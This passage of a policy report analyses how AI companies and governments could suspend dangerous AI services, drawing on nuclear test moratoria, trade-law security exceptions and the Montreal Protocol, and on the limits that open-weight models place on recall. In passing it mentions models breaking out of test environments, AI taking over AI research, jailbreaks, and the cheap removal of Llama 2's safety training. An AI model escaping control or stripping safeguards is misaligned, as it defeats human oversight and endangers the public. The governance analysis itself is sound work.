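Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s, and expect AI to bring large economic benefits once it is safe. Rivals that had suspended their services for a month might put verifiability first, since an argument over whether the condition for restarting had been met could take up most of the month.

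### Five years, and four months' notice

Finke recommends a combination in which the limits would last five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If members couldn't agree on them in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention, which committed countries mainly to research on the ozone layer two years before the Montreal Protocol set binding limits. Finke reverses that order by putting the limits first.

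This arrangement favours whoever wants to restart. A country that expected to win a race could reject every proposed condition, refuse the extension and wait for the five years to run out. Finke suggests that approval by a chosen group of members could be enough if unanimity looked unlikely, but a major power would probably insist on being in that group.

A member could also leave early after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke bases this period on a scenario in which an outside country has acquired enough chips to train a model at the treaty's limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest such data centre so far took about four months to build. A member that gave notice when construction began would therefore be free to respond by the time the outside country could start training. Four months is at the 28th percentile of notice periods in 86 international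 agreements that Barbara Koremenos and Allison Nau analysed in 2010, so most of those agreements require longer notice.

The estimate holds only if members cannot reliably see or stop an outsider's build-up and construction does not get faster. If no outsider could build leading AI, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty. The treaty is a strange example, since Japan was able to end it without giving a reason.

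Finke's reasoning leads to a notice period of hours for a deployed system. Cedar can take customers from Alder and Birch without building anything, because its model is already running. Four months' notice would also outlast a 30-day suspension. But notice is also meant to warn the parties that stay, and a very short period gives them little time to prepare. The sample agreement's six hours give Birch enough time to start its servers but not to finish a repair.

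### The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961

Advance notice of a restart matters most when each side suspects the other of preparing one. The nuclear powers had this problem during a moratorium that had no treaty, no inspectors and, for most of its duration, no agreed end date.

In March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing nuclear weapons. That summer, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect most tests, according to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003). In his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), President Dwight Eisenhower then offered to suspend US testing for one year from the start of treaty negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He said the United States might renew the suspension a year at a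 time if an inspection system was working and wider arms control was making progress.

The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to start negotiations on October 31 but not to a moratorium, according to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a history by a physicist who helped run the American tests. The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain hurried to test in September and October. The two Western powers then stopped, but the Soviet Union continued until November 3. The moratorium survived its first week only because Eisenhower chose to continue the American suspension for the time being, although he said in his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958) that the Soviet tests had released the United States from its conditional offer.

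Time magazine reported that in August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their suspensions of nuclear tests to the end of the year, and the Soviet Union said it would not test until another country did. Two days before the American suspension expired, Eisenhower declared the country "free to resume" testing. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), he promised only to announce any resumption in advance, and said that laboratory work on weapons would continue.

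After that, the moratorium held mainly because neither side wanted to break it first. According to *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (1961), a secret American intelligence estimate since published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, Soviet leaders had spent the spring of 1961 expecting the United States to test first and take the blame. Ogle's history supports this. Khrushchev told an American envoy in July that he had cheered up his scientists by predicting that an American test would release them to try their own bomb. President John F. Kennedy was also under pressure to test. The military chiefs had urged him to resume if 60 days of talks brought no agreement, and a July poll found Americans more than two to one in favour of testing.

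France was in a position like Cedar's. It had never joined the moratorium, and it exploded its fourth nuclear bomb in April 1961. The Soviet negotiator warned that further French tests might force his country to resume testing.

At the end of August, Moscow radio announced that the Soviet Union would test again, and the first bomb exploded about two days later. Over 65 days the Soviet Union carried out 45 tests, 14 of them above a megaton. One, of about 50 megatons, is still the largest man-made explosion. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September but did not test in the atmosphere until the following April. The two countries carried out more than 200 tests in 1961 and 1962, more than in the five years before the moratorium.

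### How long the Soviet Union had prepared

In his March 1962 broadcast *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (White House, 1962), Kennedy said that the Soviet Union had been secretly preparing nuclear tests "for many months" while its diplomats negotiated. Time's *The Atom* reported that most experts thought the preparations had taken at least a year, and that some suspected the Soviets had been testing underground all along.

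Other evidence suggests that the Soviet Union decided late to resume nuclear testing. Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July 1961 that he would end the moratorium, and only the physicist Andrei Sakharov openly objected, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. The largest bomb was ready 16 weeks after its designers began work, according to the Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Soviet Union*.

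Both accounts can be true. American intelligence analysts estimated that the decision came in late July, but that the Soviets had been preparing their test sites for many months in case they needed them. The American defence secretary, Neil McElroy, had also ordered preparations for two series of tests in 1960, according to the 1959 *Letter From McElroy to Eisenhower*. He put off spending $30 million to $40 million on the larger series until the outcome of the negotiations was clearer, but kept the plans up to date and continued to buy equipment that took a long time to make.

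The two sides differed in how much they kept ready for testing. The United States had disbanded its organisation for overseas tests and dismantled most of its Pacific test site. It also had more difficulty preparing quietly. Ogle writes that as late as August 1961, officials held off drilling new test holes in Nevada because they feared the public would find out.

Kennedy concluded that the United States should never again offer a moratorium without inspection. He also rejected merely staying ready to test, because he thought good scientists would not keep working on an experiment that might never happen. Even so, the three powers went 34 months without a known test, although any of them could have ended the arrangement in a day.

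### The race to reopen

An AI company would find it much easier to stay ready to restart than the United States did. Weights on a disk don't decay, and if the servers are standing by, a service can return within minutes. Neither Alder nor Birch would have to fear a slow restart like the American one, so each would have more reason to worry about what the other had added during the suspension.

A suspension can speed up research if training continues. Suppose Alder normally uses a quarter of its chips to serve customers and the rest for research. Moving the idle quarter to research during a suspension would give its researchers a third more computing power. If research speed grows with the square root of computing power, as Gan assumes, research would go about 15% faster, and 30 days of suspension would produce almost 35 days' worth of normal progress. Alder could then return with a better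 model than the one it switched off. New chips would add to this advantage, for the same reason that the response window shrinks during a research pause.

Adding a training pause would not completely prevent this. The AI Futures Project warns that companies could use a pause to generate training data for later, and that their engineers would keep finding ways to run existing models more cheaply.

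The first company to return would also have the market to itself for a while. Suppose Alder and Birch each have 5 million subscribers paying $20 a month, and Birch reopens a day before Alder. If 4% of Alder's subscribers switch and never come back, Birch gains 200,000 subscribers and $4 million in monthly revenue. Alder can make the same calculation, so both have a reason to submit a hasty repair. Anthropic didn't face this race when Fable 5 returned in July, because its rivals had never suspended their systems.

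### Slowing the race down

Using the same certifier for both firms is the most useful remedy, because neither firm can then declare its own repair good enough. The certifier still needs a rule for firms that finish at different times, such as when Alder's repair passes on day 6 and Birch's on day 20.

| Rule | Alder returns | Birch returns | Days Alder has the market to itself | Days Alder waits with a working repair |
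|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each returns when its own repair passes | Day 6 | Day 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Both return when both repairs have passed | Day 20 | Day 20 | 0 | 14 |
| The faster firm waits up to five days | Day 11 | Day 20 | 9 | 5 |
| Both return on day 30 | Day 30 | Day 30 | 0 | 24 |

Letting each firm return separately encourages quick repairs, which is good if the certifier is strict but dangerous otherwise. A joint return removes the advantage of finishing first, but Birch then has little reason to hurry and can keep a safe model off the market. The five-day wait is a reasonable compromise because it gives a firm that is nearly finished time to catch up, while a firm that is far behind still loses customers. The certifier would also have to examine both repairs at the same time, or the firm it examined first would have an advantage.

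A staggered restart limits the damage if the certifier is wrong. Suppose the repair has failed and Alder receives 500,000 dangerous requests a month. If it returns at full capacity and the certifier takes three days to notice, about 50,000 dangerous requests get through. At a tenth of normal capacity, about 5,000 do. The firm should first restore access to customers it has vetted, since attackers will be keen to get in early. If both firms have to follow the same steps, neither can win over many of the other's customers in the first few days.

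The firms could also agree to restart at the old capability level, so that neither profits from what it built during the suspension. Before switching off its model, each firm would give the certifier a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The certifier could then check that the returning model was the same one. This works well if the repair is a separate filter, like the classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5. If the firm has to retrain the model, the fingerprint will no longer match, so the certifier has to test whether the model has become more capable as well as safer. The firms would also need to delay their next models, because otherwise Alder could restart its old model and launch the successor a day later.

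A fixed wait would provide that delay. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days is the best-known version, although it applies to development and would not stop a company from selling its new model. A government agency could make the wait much longer. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who wants AI companies to stop altogether, calls this promise "lame" in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026).

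Forecasts suggest that such a wait would slow AI progress only modestly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. They use a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works. The effect is small because researchers would keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

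A fixed wait after a suspension could make restarting safer. If both firms had to wait ten days after their repairs passed the required checks, outsiders could spend that time attacking the repaired models in a closed test. A thousand people working eight hours a day would put in 80,000 hours, far more than the 3,000 in the experiment that Finke describes. But customers would be without the service for ten more days.

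The AI Futures Project's proposals for the United States begin with a complete pause in AI development, which would end once the government had better controls in place. One option would then let companies resume some research but require them to spend perhaps a quarter of their computing power on safety work and publish the results. Another would let them use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. A similar rule for suspended services could keep any model trained during the suspension off the market for a set number of months.

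The project's international proposal, Plan A, is a negotiated slowdown. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research first and then try to negotiate such a deal with China. Companies would not build the most dangerous systems until people knew with high confidence how to make them safe. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind, even if no one had made the technology safer.

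## National-security and critical-use exemptions

Some operators would expect to keep their systems running throughout a suspension. Governments would ask for exemptions for the systems that armies, intelligence agencies, hospitals, power companies and network defenders depend on. Every party would then have a reason to describe its ordinary use as critical.

### Why no state would sign without them

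*The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (IELP Blog, 2026) reproduces a March 2026 statement in which the United States told the World Trade Organization (WTO) that "no Member would or should be expected to withdraw a measure" it considers necessary for its essential security. The statement was about trade, but a government that won't let outsiders question a trade barrier is unlikely to let them switch off a military AI system. If the United States and China would sign only an agreement that exempted a fifth of their AI use, that agreement would stop the other four fifths, which is more than a stricter agreement they refused to sign would achieve.

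Exemptions also prevent pointless harm. In the sample agreement between Alder and Birch, the fault lets strangers extract attack code. A hospital tool that reads lists of drugs and sends back warnings adds almost nothing to that danger. If it catches 20 dangerous combinations a week that pharmacists would have missed, switching it off for 30 days puts more than 80 patients at risk.

Cyber defence is a harder case because defenders want the same ability that makes the model dangerous. A team looking for vulnerabilities in its own power grid's software does almost the same work as a team looking for them in a rival's, so an inspector reading the logs might not be able to tell the two apart.

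### How far governments rely on commercial models

The size of a government exemption depends on how many agencies use the suspended model and whether they have a substitute. The website Live in the Future reports that Claude had been the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks, under an arrangement worth up to $200 million. Five months later, the Pentagon had the eight agreements that the Fudan researchers mentioned, with Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, OpenAI, Reflection AI, SpaceX and Oracle.

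The Pentagon's removal of Claude suggests how quickly a military can stop using a model. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Claude was widely embedded in the military when the six-month phase-out began. Amodei offered to keep supplying it at nominal cost throughout the transition, according to The Washington Times (2026). In June the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said the transition was about two-thirds done. MeriTalk (2026) adds that military units and defence contractors had until September 29 to finish, and that OpenAI's and Google's models were replacing Claude on classified networks with minimal disruption.

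The disruption was small partly because replacements were available. In a joint suspension, OpenAI's and Google's models might be suspended too. A six-month changeover would also take longer than a 30-day suspension, so an army would need an exemption or a fallback model it had already tested. If older models stayed on, the exemption could be much narrower.

### How a fifth becomes two fifths

Suppose the United States and China agree to suspend their best AI models except for critical uses, which really account for 20% of normal use in each country. The US government then decides that a Navy contractor's coding assistant is critical because the code ends up on ships. This and similar decisions exempt another 20% of normal use. China does the same, so 40% continues in both countries.

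Beijing may be able to estimate the American total from electricity use and other intelligence, but the same total fits several explanations.

| What the United States really needs | What it relabels | What Beijing sees running |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 40 |
| 30 | 10 | 40 |
| 40 | 0 | 40 |

If Beijing restarts its models whenever it sees more than 20 exempt units, it may end an agreement that an honest American government is keeping. If it tolerates 40, Washington can relabel 20 units as exempt without penalty. Beijing's easiest response is to relabel 20 of its own, which is hard for Washington to object to.

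The remaining danger depends on its source. If criminals are exploiting a jailbreak and the exempt users are soldiers and hospital staff, the suspension could remove nearly all the danger even if 40% of use continues. If the models themselves are breaking out of their test environments, the copies still running could be enough to cause a disaster. In either case, each side keeps the uses it values most, so by suspending 60% of use it loses less than 60% of the systems' value.

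### Security exceptions in trade law

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a member take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must relate to nuclear materials, military supplies, or a war or other emergency in international relations.

The first WTO panel to rule on Article XXI heard a complaint by Ukraine against Russia. From January 2016, Russia required Ukrainian road and rail freight bound for Kazakhstan to enter through Belarus, and in July it barred some goods from crossing Russia. According to the panel's report (WTO, 2019), Russia argued that the panel had no jurisdiction and could only record that Russia had invoked the article. The law firm Mayer Brown (2019) quotes Russia's view that the exception was "totally self-judging".

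The WTO panel disagreed with Russia but still ruled in its favor. The panel decided for itself that an emergency existed and that Russia had acted during it. It then let Russia judge which measures were necessary, provided that Russia acted in good faith and the measures had some plausible connection to its security. *Russia—Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit*, a legal commentary on the case, notes that it was unusual for a WTO panel to find no violation at all. Under a similar test for AI, a government could not exempt a film studio's video generator, but it could probably exempt a Navy contractor's coding assistant.

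Governments have cited national security in trade matters much more often in recent years. *Soaring Abuse of "National Security" Exceptions Has Wrecked the Multilateral Trading System* (Steil and Harding, 2024) counts a record 95 notifications in 2024 in which WTO members cited national security for proposed technical rules. Some concerned cocoa beans, animal feed and doorframes. Poorer countries made 66 of these notifications in 2024, up from almost none in 2019. The notifications are an imperfect measure of abuse, since a government can mention security in one without relying on Article XXI. But the WTO's annual report also describes growing use of security exceptions, according to *WTO complaints rose in 2025 as members pursue reform, annual report says* (MLex, 2026).

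WTO review has become weaker. The United States has blocked appointments to the appeals body, which has had no members since 2020, so a government that loses a case can appeal and keep the ruling from taking effect. In the March proposal, the United States wanted panels only to note that a member had claimed the security exception, as Russia had requested in its dispute with Ukraine.

The Biden administration had made a similar proposal in December 2024, but with more emphasis on compensation. A country hurt by a security measure could seek a "rebalancing" of trade concessions without asking anyone to judge whether the measure was justified. This could be useful for AI because a government wouldn't have to explain what its army is doing.

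### A quota that shrank to three tonnes

Farmers use methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer, to kill pests in soil. The Montreal Protocol required richer countries to phase it out by 2005 and developing countries by 2015, with an exemption for critical uses. To get an exemption, a government has to show that going without the gas would significantly disrupt a market and that users have no feasible alternative. A panel of outside experts reviews the request, and the treaty's members then approve an amount. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, lists many such decisions, each covering only one or two named years.

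The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) records that the members approved about 16,050 tonnes of methyl bromide for 2005 and 2.85 tonnes for 2025. The entire 2025 amount was for a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada. The experts sometimes recommended less than a government had asked for. American growers wanted at least 33 million pounds a year in the early rounds, but the approved amount fell to 14.8 million pounds in 2007 (Enebak, *Methyl bromide and the Montreal Protocol*, 2007).

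The same treaty has a much looser exemption for quarantine, which covers fumigation to stop pests spreading and some treatment of goods before export. Governments certify these uses themselves, and there is no cap on them. The quarantine figures come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

| Year | Approved critical uses (tonnes) | Self-certified quarantine uses (tonnes) |
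|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 3,572 | 10,956 |
| 2015 | 745 | 8,174 |
| 2020 | 83 | 9,540 |
| 2024 | 3.9 | 8,003 |

By 2024 the uncapped quarantine exemption was about 2,000 times as large as the capped critical-use exemption. As early as 2007, Scott Enebak, who directed a cooperative of tree nurseries in the American South, wrote that critical-use exemptions would end and that getting nurseries' fumigation accepted as quarantine use was the "most prudent way to continue". *Soil fumigation* (Enebak, 2012) reports that the cooperative asked for 246,000 pounds of fumigant for 2011, that the US Environmental Protection Agency counted 83,000 of those pounds as quarantine use, and that the European Union objected. The EU argued that quarantine meant stopping pests at international borders, while the United States was also counting rules about movement between American states.

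Relabelling explains only part of the gap, and much of the fumigation does stop pests. Quarantine use fell by 27% between 2010 and 2024, so growers can't have moved all their critical uses into it. NAPPO, a plant-health organisation for North America, points out that agricultural trade grew and that quarantine use per unit of trade may have declined.

The approved quota has weaknesses too. The expert panel thinks countries may hold about 1,000 tonnes in old stocks that they don't have to report, far more than the members now approve. Enebak says an application took up to three years, and his cooperative's 2010 application ran to 79 pages. Under a similar process, hospitals would need an exemption approved long before anyone found a fault in their AI model.

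### Permits for scientific whaling

The International Convention for the Regulation of Whaling lets each government issue permits to its own nationals to kill whales for scientific research, on whatever conditions it "thinks fit". In 1982 the convention's members agreed to stop commercial whaling. Japan withdrew its objection to the ban in 1986 and began a research programme the following season. Japan killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales under that programme over 18 years, then started a second one in 2005 with a catch target about twice as high. Other countries' scientists could comment on the permits but not refuse them.

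Australia sued in 2010. In *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the International Court of Justice held by 12 votes to 4 that the second programme's permits were not for scientific research. It said that whether a state's whaling was for research could not "depend simply on that State's perception". The court asked whether the programme's design and the number of whales killed were reasonable given its stated aims. It did not judge the value of the research or the motives of individual officials.

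Japan aimed to kill about 850 minke whales a year but killed only 103 in the 2012–13 season. It said it could still get meaningful results, which made the target hard to justify. The programme had killed about 3,600 minke whales by then, and Japan could cite only two peer-reviewed papers. A reviewer could likewise compare planned and actual use if a government exempted 10,000 chips for hospitals and the hospitals used 1,200.

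But the ruling came 27 years after the first permits, by which time Japan had killed more than 10,000 whales under such permits. The court cancelled the existing permits and barred Japan from issuing more under that programme, but didn't rule out permits for a different one. Japan designed a smaller programme and killed 333 minke whales in the Antarctic in 2015–16. In 2019 it left the convention, stopped hunting in the Antarctic and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

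In August 2026 an American judge, Rita Lin, tested a security claim in much the same way, ruling that the Pentagon had unlawfully designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. She wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishing critics, and noted that the Pentagon had kept pursuing work with the company despite its stated fears, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that a Pentagon official said the following week that the designation still stood.

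### What AI laws and proposals leave out

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever operates them. This exclusion does not cover systems that also serve civilians. If the European Commission ordered a company to withdraw a model from the market, a ministry running its own copy for military planning could argue that the order did not apply to that copy.

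The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI goes further and excludes national defence altogether. Its parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national-security interests, although they must still respect international law. Article XXI of the GATT requires a war, an emergency or some connection with weapons, but neither the AI Act nor the convention requires a government to show that anything unusual is happening.

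Proposals to slow AI development have had less need for exemptions because they mostly leave existing services running. Plan A, for example, wouldn't require a hospital to give up the model it already uses. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues explicitly exempts safe, specialised AI such as self-driving cars. Its inspectors would also check that permitted medium-scale training used only approved methods, for instance from a list. A suspension could similarly have a list of approved uses.

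The White House Accord, the Schiff–Banks bill and Representative Latta's amendment wouldn't require anyone to switch off a model, so they don't need exemptions. A country that wanted to turn one of these texts into a suspension agreement would have to write the exemptions itself.

The US government has already improvised an exemption by letting trusted institutions use Mythos 5 again before it lifted the rest of its June restrictions. This was closer to the methyl bromide process than to Article XXI, because someone other than the user decided who qualified. But the same government imposed the restrictions and granted the exemptions, and no rival had to accept its list of exempt institutions.

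### Keeping an exemption small

A quota on exemptions discourages countries from relabelling ordinary systems as critical. If the United States may run only 20 units, every unit it gives to a Navy contractor's coding assistant has to come from a hospital or a power company, so nobody has to judge whether the assistant is critical. The parties would still exaggerate their needs while negotiating the quota, so outside experts should check the requests, as they do for methyl bromide exemptions.

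Expiry dates require the user to justify each renewal. They are especially useful if the exemption is meant to give a hospital time to move to an older model.

Isolation means running exempt systems on separate servers that do only the approved job. A prescription checker that accepts only lists of drugs is much harder to misuse than a general chatbot, and is useless for AI research. Separate servers also make a quota easier to verify. If Alder normally serves its model on 50,000 chips and may keep 2,500 running in one named building, the tester can count chips there instead of reading patients' records. The tester still has to check that the model isn't running anywhere else.

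Alder and Birch could combine all four remedies in a clause like this:

> Each firm may keep its affected model running for users the tester approved before reporting the fault. Exempt copies may use no more than 5% of the chips that served the model in the previous month. They must run on separate servers, accept only the approved kinds of request and do no AI research. Each approval expires after seven days unless the tester renews it.

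The clause would work well for hospitals and reasonably well for power companies. It would suit network defenders less well, because they need the model to look for unfamiliar flaws and can't list every request in advance. For them, the tester could instead approve named teams and let them examine only software they own or have permission to test.

No army would accept such a clause, because it would have to tell an outsider what it was using the model for. The Biden administration's rebalancing idea offers a way round this. Each government could exempt as much military use as it liked without giving reasons, provided it declared the amount and let the other side run the same amount. Washington would then gain no advantage over Beijing by relabelling another 20 units as military. They could still gradually raise their exemptions to 40 units together, so they would also need a ceiling on exemptions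 that fell each week.

Both governments would have to declare their totals honestly, and checking them would mean counting chips in military data centres. This raises the problem that Coe and Vaynman found in arms control, because each government would learn where the other's army runs its best model and could target those buildings.

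## Open-weight models and copies that cannot be recalled

Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights. The developer can stop the model on its own servers, but it can't switch off copies on other people's. Nobody can count those copies either, whereas inspectors can count the chips in a military data centre if its government lets them in.

### Four kinds of copy

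| Kind of copy | Who controls the servers | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The developer or its cloud provider | Stop it, repair it or refuse particular users |
| Licensed copy | The customer | End the licence, withhold updates or sue |
| Open-weight model | Anyone who downloads it | Close its own download page and publish a repaired version |
| Stolen weights | The thief | Call the police and ask websites to remove public copies |

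A developer could keep more control over a licensed copy by encrypting it so that it needs a new key every day. This would work only if the customer's hardware prevented anyone from copying the decrypted weights. Anthropic says it has no such control over the models the Pentagon runs.

Model copies shared with a restricted group can become public. Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and somebody posted the weights on a public forum about a week later. Meta asked websites to take them down, but people kept sharing them. In January 2024, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked a model that the French company had supplied privately.

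The developer of an open-weight model has usually given up its legal control as well. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, publishes its V4.1 Flash model under the MIT licence, which has no clause for withdrawing permission. DeepSeek could publish a safer version, but an attacker would keep the old one. Attackers can also remove a model's safeguards. In 2023, Simon Lermen and two other researchers undid the safety training of Meta's largest Llama 2 model for less than $200.

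### How far the best open models trail

The strongest open-weight model in late 2026 is probably Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Moonshot launched it as a hosted service on October 23 and posted the weights on November 4, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). Its main open rivals include V4.1 Flash from DeepSeek and GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. American companies publish weights too. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, called Reflection's Beam the strongest American model under a permissive licence in October.

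The size of the gap between open and closed models depends on the test. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports that Kimi beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of coding tasks, by 65.7% to 58.2%. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Kimi also beat Astra on an overall index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) released a new version of the index, which gives 60% of its weight to tests with private questions or answers. The gap between the best open and closed models widened from 3 points to 12, with Kimi on 46 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 58. A LessWrong analysis of 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, even without meaning to,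 so the private tests are probably the better guide.

Other researchers estimate how long open models take to catch up with closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists separate estimates for general ability and for hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) gives the UK AI Security Institute's figure for hacking. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) measures two recent models.

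| Estimate | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, general ability | May 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AI Security Institute, hacking | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka, Amazon's Ergo | December 2026 | 177 days |

Ergo caught up with Claude Fable 5, a closed model, according to EconoTimes. Amazon's warning had led the government to take Fable 5 offline. Amazon thus had an open-weight model with a similar general score less than six months after Fable 5's release. The score doesn't show that Ergo is as good at hacking as Fable 5.

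### What it takes to run one

Brand and Lambert report that V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Stored at 8 bits each, they fill 552 gigabytes. An Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so seven chips can hold the weights, and an eighth leaves room for users' requests. Eight H100s cost about $250,000 at 2025 prices. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 35 chips for its weights at 8 bits, or 18 if they were compressed to 4 bits, which can make the answers slightly worse.

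A company with suitable servers could download V4.1 Flash in about 75 minutes over a one-gigabit connection. DeepSeek's download page gives a single command for starting the model, which then accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's API. A customer whose software already uses that format may need to change little more than the server address and model name.

Most customers don't need their own servers, because other companies host open models for them. An open model may also be good enough for their work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Hugging Face, the main site for downloading weights, has more than 200,000 text-generating models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that five of the site's ten most downloaded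 in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

One customer can leave a suspended service within hours, but millions can't all leave at once because other providers may not have enough computing capacity. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3 in July, it ran short of capacity and stopped taking new subscribers after three days (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). If Alder normally serves its model on 50,000 chips, its customers would need about as much capacity elsewhere.

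### Equal promises with unequal effects

Suppose Alder's and Birch's models each get 100 units of use, but Birch has published its model's weights. Alder serves all 100 units from its own servers. Birch serves only 30 from its own, while commercial hosts serve 50 and customers run the other 20 themselves.

| What the agreement switches off | Alder's model still running | Birch's model still running |
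|---|---|---|
| Each firm's own servers | 0 | 70 |
| Each firm's own servers and all commercial hosts | 0 | 20 |

If the agreement between Alder and Birch covers only the firms' own servers, both can keep their promises while Alder's customers move to copies of Birch's model that other people run. Alder would be foolish to sign such an agreement, so the matching condition has to specify whose copies count.

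An agreement between the United States and China would have the same problem, because the strongest American models are mostly hosted, while the strongest Chinese ones mostly have published weights. But some American companies host Chinese models. Each government could promise to stop every listed model on commercial servers in its own territory, whoever made it. Washington would then switch off hosted copies of Kimi in American data centres without Beijing's help. The effect would still be unequal, because a Chinese company could run Kimi privately but an American company couldn't do the same with Claude. Beijing would also worry, because it couldn't stop a foreign criminal from using Kimi against Chinese targets.

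### Whether open copies make suspension pointless

Sceptics argue that switching off a hosted model achieves nothing if attackers can use a free one. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis gave them some support in July when he warned that within 18 months, open models beyond any government's control could have today's hacking capabilities and pose far graver biological and nuclear threats (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

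Supporters of suspension reply that the models most worth suspending are the strongest ones, which are still closed. British and American government testers examined Kimi K3's hacking ability in July, including whether it could turn a known vulnerability into a working attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, while leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026).

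A model less capable than the leading ones can still be dangerous. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive the update, which shows attackers where the flaws are. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each.

The gap between closed and open models also limits how long a suspension is useful. Suppose a closed model gains a dangerous ability in January, its developer suspends the model in April, and an open model gains the same ability in July. The suspension can keep the ability from attackers for at most three months. A 30-day suspension could be worthwhile in this case, but a three-year one would mostly deprive honest customers of the model.

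Running costs matter because some dangers need far more computing power than others. If H100s rent for $3 an hour, eight cost about $17,000 a month, which a criminal gang could afford. Renting 50,000 would cost $108 million a month, and the data centre's owner would notice who was using them. The sceptics are therefore right about attacks that a good enough open model could carry out on one server. They are mostly wrong about dangers that require huge numbers of copies, such as AI taking over most AI research, because governments can find and regulate the data centres involved.

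The best evidence on whether a particular suspension would help would be the cost of a successful attack with the suspended model and with the best open-weight model. Testers should first remove the open-weight model's safeguards, as an attacker would. If an attack costs $100 with Alder's model and $1,000 with the best open-weight model, suspending Alder's model cuts the number of attacks a gang can carry out with $50,000 from 500 to 50. If an attack costs $1,000 with either model, the suspension barely hinders the gang. Similarly, a jailbreak of a hosted model matters only if that model can do something that open-weight models can't do as cheaply.

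### Websites, hosts and chips

Hugging Face could remove a dangerous model within minutes. This would stop some newcomers from getting it, but people who already had the weights could keep using and sharing them.

Companies that sell access to an open model are a better target for a suspension order, because they know which model they are running and can stop it. A cloud provider that only rents out servers may not know what its customers run on them. The order would also have to define which modified copies it covers. The US Department of Homeland Security recently restricted DeepSeek's models in federal civilian procurement, and Brand and Lambert ask whether that covers Nvidia's Nemotron models, whose training relied heavily on DeepSeek's.

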